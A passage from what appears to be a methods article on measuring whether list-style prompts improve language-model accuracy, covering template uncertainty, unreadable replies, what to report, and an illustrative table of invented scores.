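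Whether the result holds for other wordings is a separate question, and answering it takes more than a few templates. Suppose three list templates gain 1, 5 and 9 points. Their average gain is 5, but the 95% interval for the average across all similar templates runs from about −5 to 15. Ten templates with the same average and spread would narrow it to about 2 to 8. Neither interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which affects every template because all are tested on the same ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that three phrasings are too few to measure an effect of wording precisely, and that repeating one phrasing doesn't measure it at all.

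Adding more questions doesn't make up for using only one judge and one prompt. In Messing's simulations with chatbot comparisons, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time when there were 2,000 comparisons, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that one combination.

### Answers that the software can't read

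In a second test, direct answers are right on 300 of 400 questions, or 75%. List answers are right on 288, but software can't find an answer in another 40 replies. The list format scores 80% (288 of 360) if the tester drops those 40 replies, and 72% (288 of 400) if the tester counts them as wrong. The same replies can therefore put the list format 5 points ahead of direct answers or 3 points behind.

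Dropping questions from only one format's score is the less fair of the two treatments, because unreadable replies may come mostly from hard questions. Suppose direct answers were right on only 12 of the 40 questions where the list replies were unreadable. They would then be right on 288 of the other 360, the same number as the lists. The lists' 5-point advantage would come entirely from leaving those hard questions out of their score.

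The best solution is to read the 40 replies in which software couldn't find an answer. If 12 of them contain the right answer, the two formats tie at 75%. If all 40 do, the list format scores 82%. Counting these replies as wrong is still reasonable for someone who will run the prompt automatically, since they can't use an answer that software can't find.

Lists are especially likely to cause this problem. The software that Lehmann and colleagues used for comparisons first checked whether the reply contained exactly one of the two names. That works well for direct answers, but a list describing both rivers always contains both names. Longer replies also reach length limits more often. Messing left out one MMLU prompt that didn't ask for a letter, because many of its replies were cut off. The four remaining prompts scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, and differences between prompts accounted for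 2.7% of the uncertainty in the overall result. Counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

Replies in every condition, including the direct answer, should end with the same final line format, such as "Answer:" followed by a name, and the software should read only that line. The length limit should be high enough that almost no reply reaches it. If a second model has to interpret unclear replies, it should see only the end of each one, so that it can't identify which prompt produced the reply or favor it for having a neat list.

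### What to report and how to read the results

Readers can't judge a gain without knowing what else the tester tried. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, ran 600 combinations of prompt settings on three questions from an American election survey. They argue that undisclosed choices of prompt give researchers the same freedom to find a result as undisclosed choices of analysis. A short report on a prompt format should include:

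- the exact model, the date, the reasoning setting and the number of reasoning tokens
- every template in full, including the ones that the tester tried and dropped
- the accuracy for each item order, each direction of the question and each template
- the number of questions that only one prompt got right, with a 95% interval that allows for related questions
- the number of unreadable replies in each condition, and the score with and without them
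- the tokens, time and money that each answer took

The pattern across conditions can then suggest where a gain came from. The table shows invented accuracy scores for three simple cases. In each case, a list raises accuracy from 75% to 80% and the model does no hidden reasoning.

| Condition | Better recall (%) | Extra computation (%) | Format artefact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75 | 75 | 75 |
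| Filler, then answer | 75 | 80 | 75 |
| Answer, then list | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| List, then answer | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In the last column, the gain comes from wording that the two list prompts share, such as a clearer instruction about how to answer. A gain can also be an artefact of item order or scoring. An order effect disappears when the tester averages both orders, and a scoring effect disappears when someone reads the replies.

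Real results will be less clear-cut. A list might add 2 points through extra computation and 3 through its content. With 400 questions, each difference could have a margin of error of more than 4 points, as in the paired example, so a filler score of 77% or 78% would fit any of the three explanations. Halving that margin takes about 1,600 questions.

The first column needs one more check, because a list that beats filler may improve recall or may only help the model use what it already recalls. Asking for each river's length separately can distinguish the two. If a model gives both lengths correctly when asked for each alone, but names the right river only after writing a list, the list helped it use numbers it could already produce. If the model gets a length wrong when asked for it alone but right in the list more often than the reverse, the list has improved its recall.
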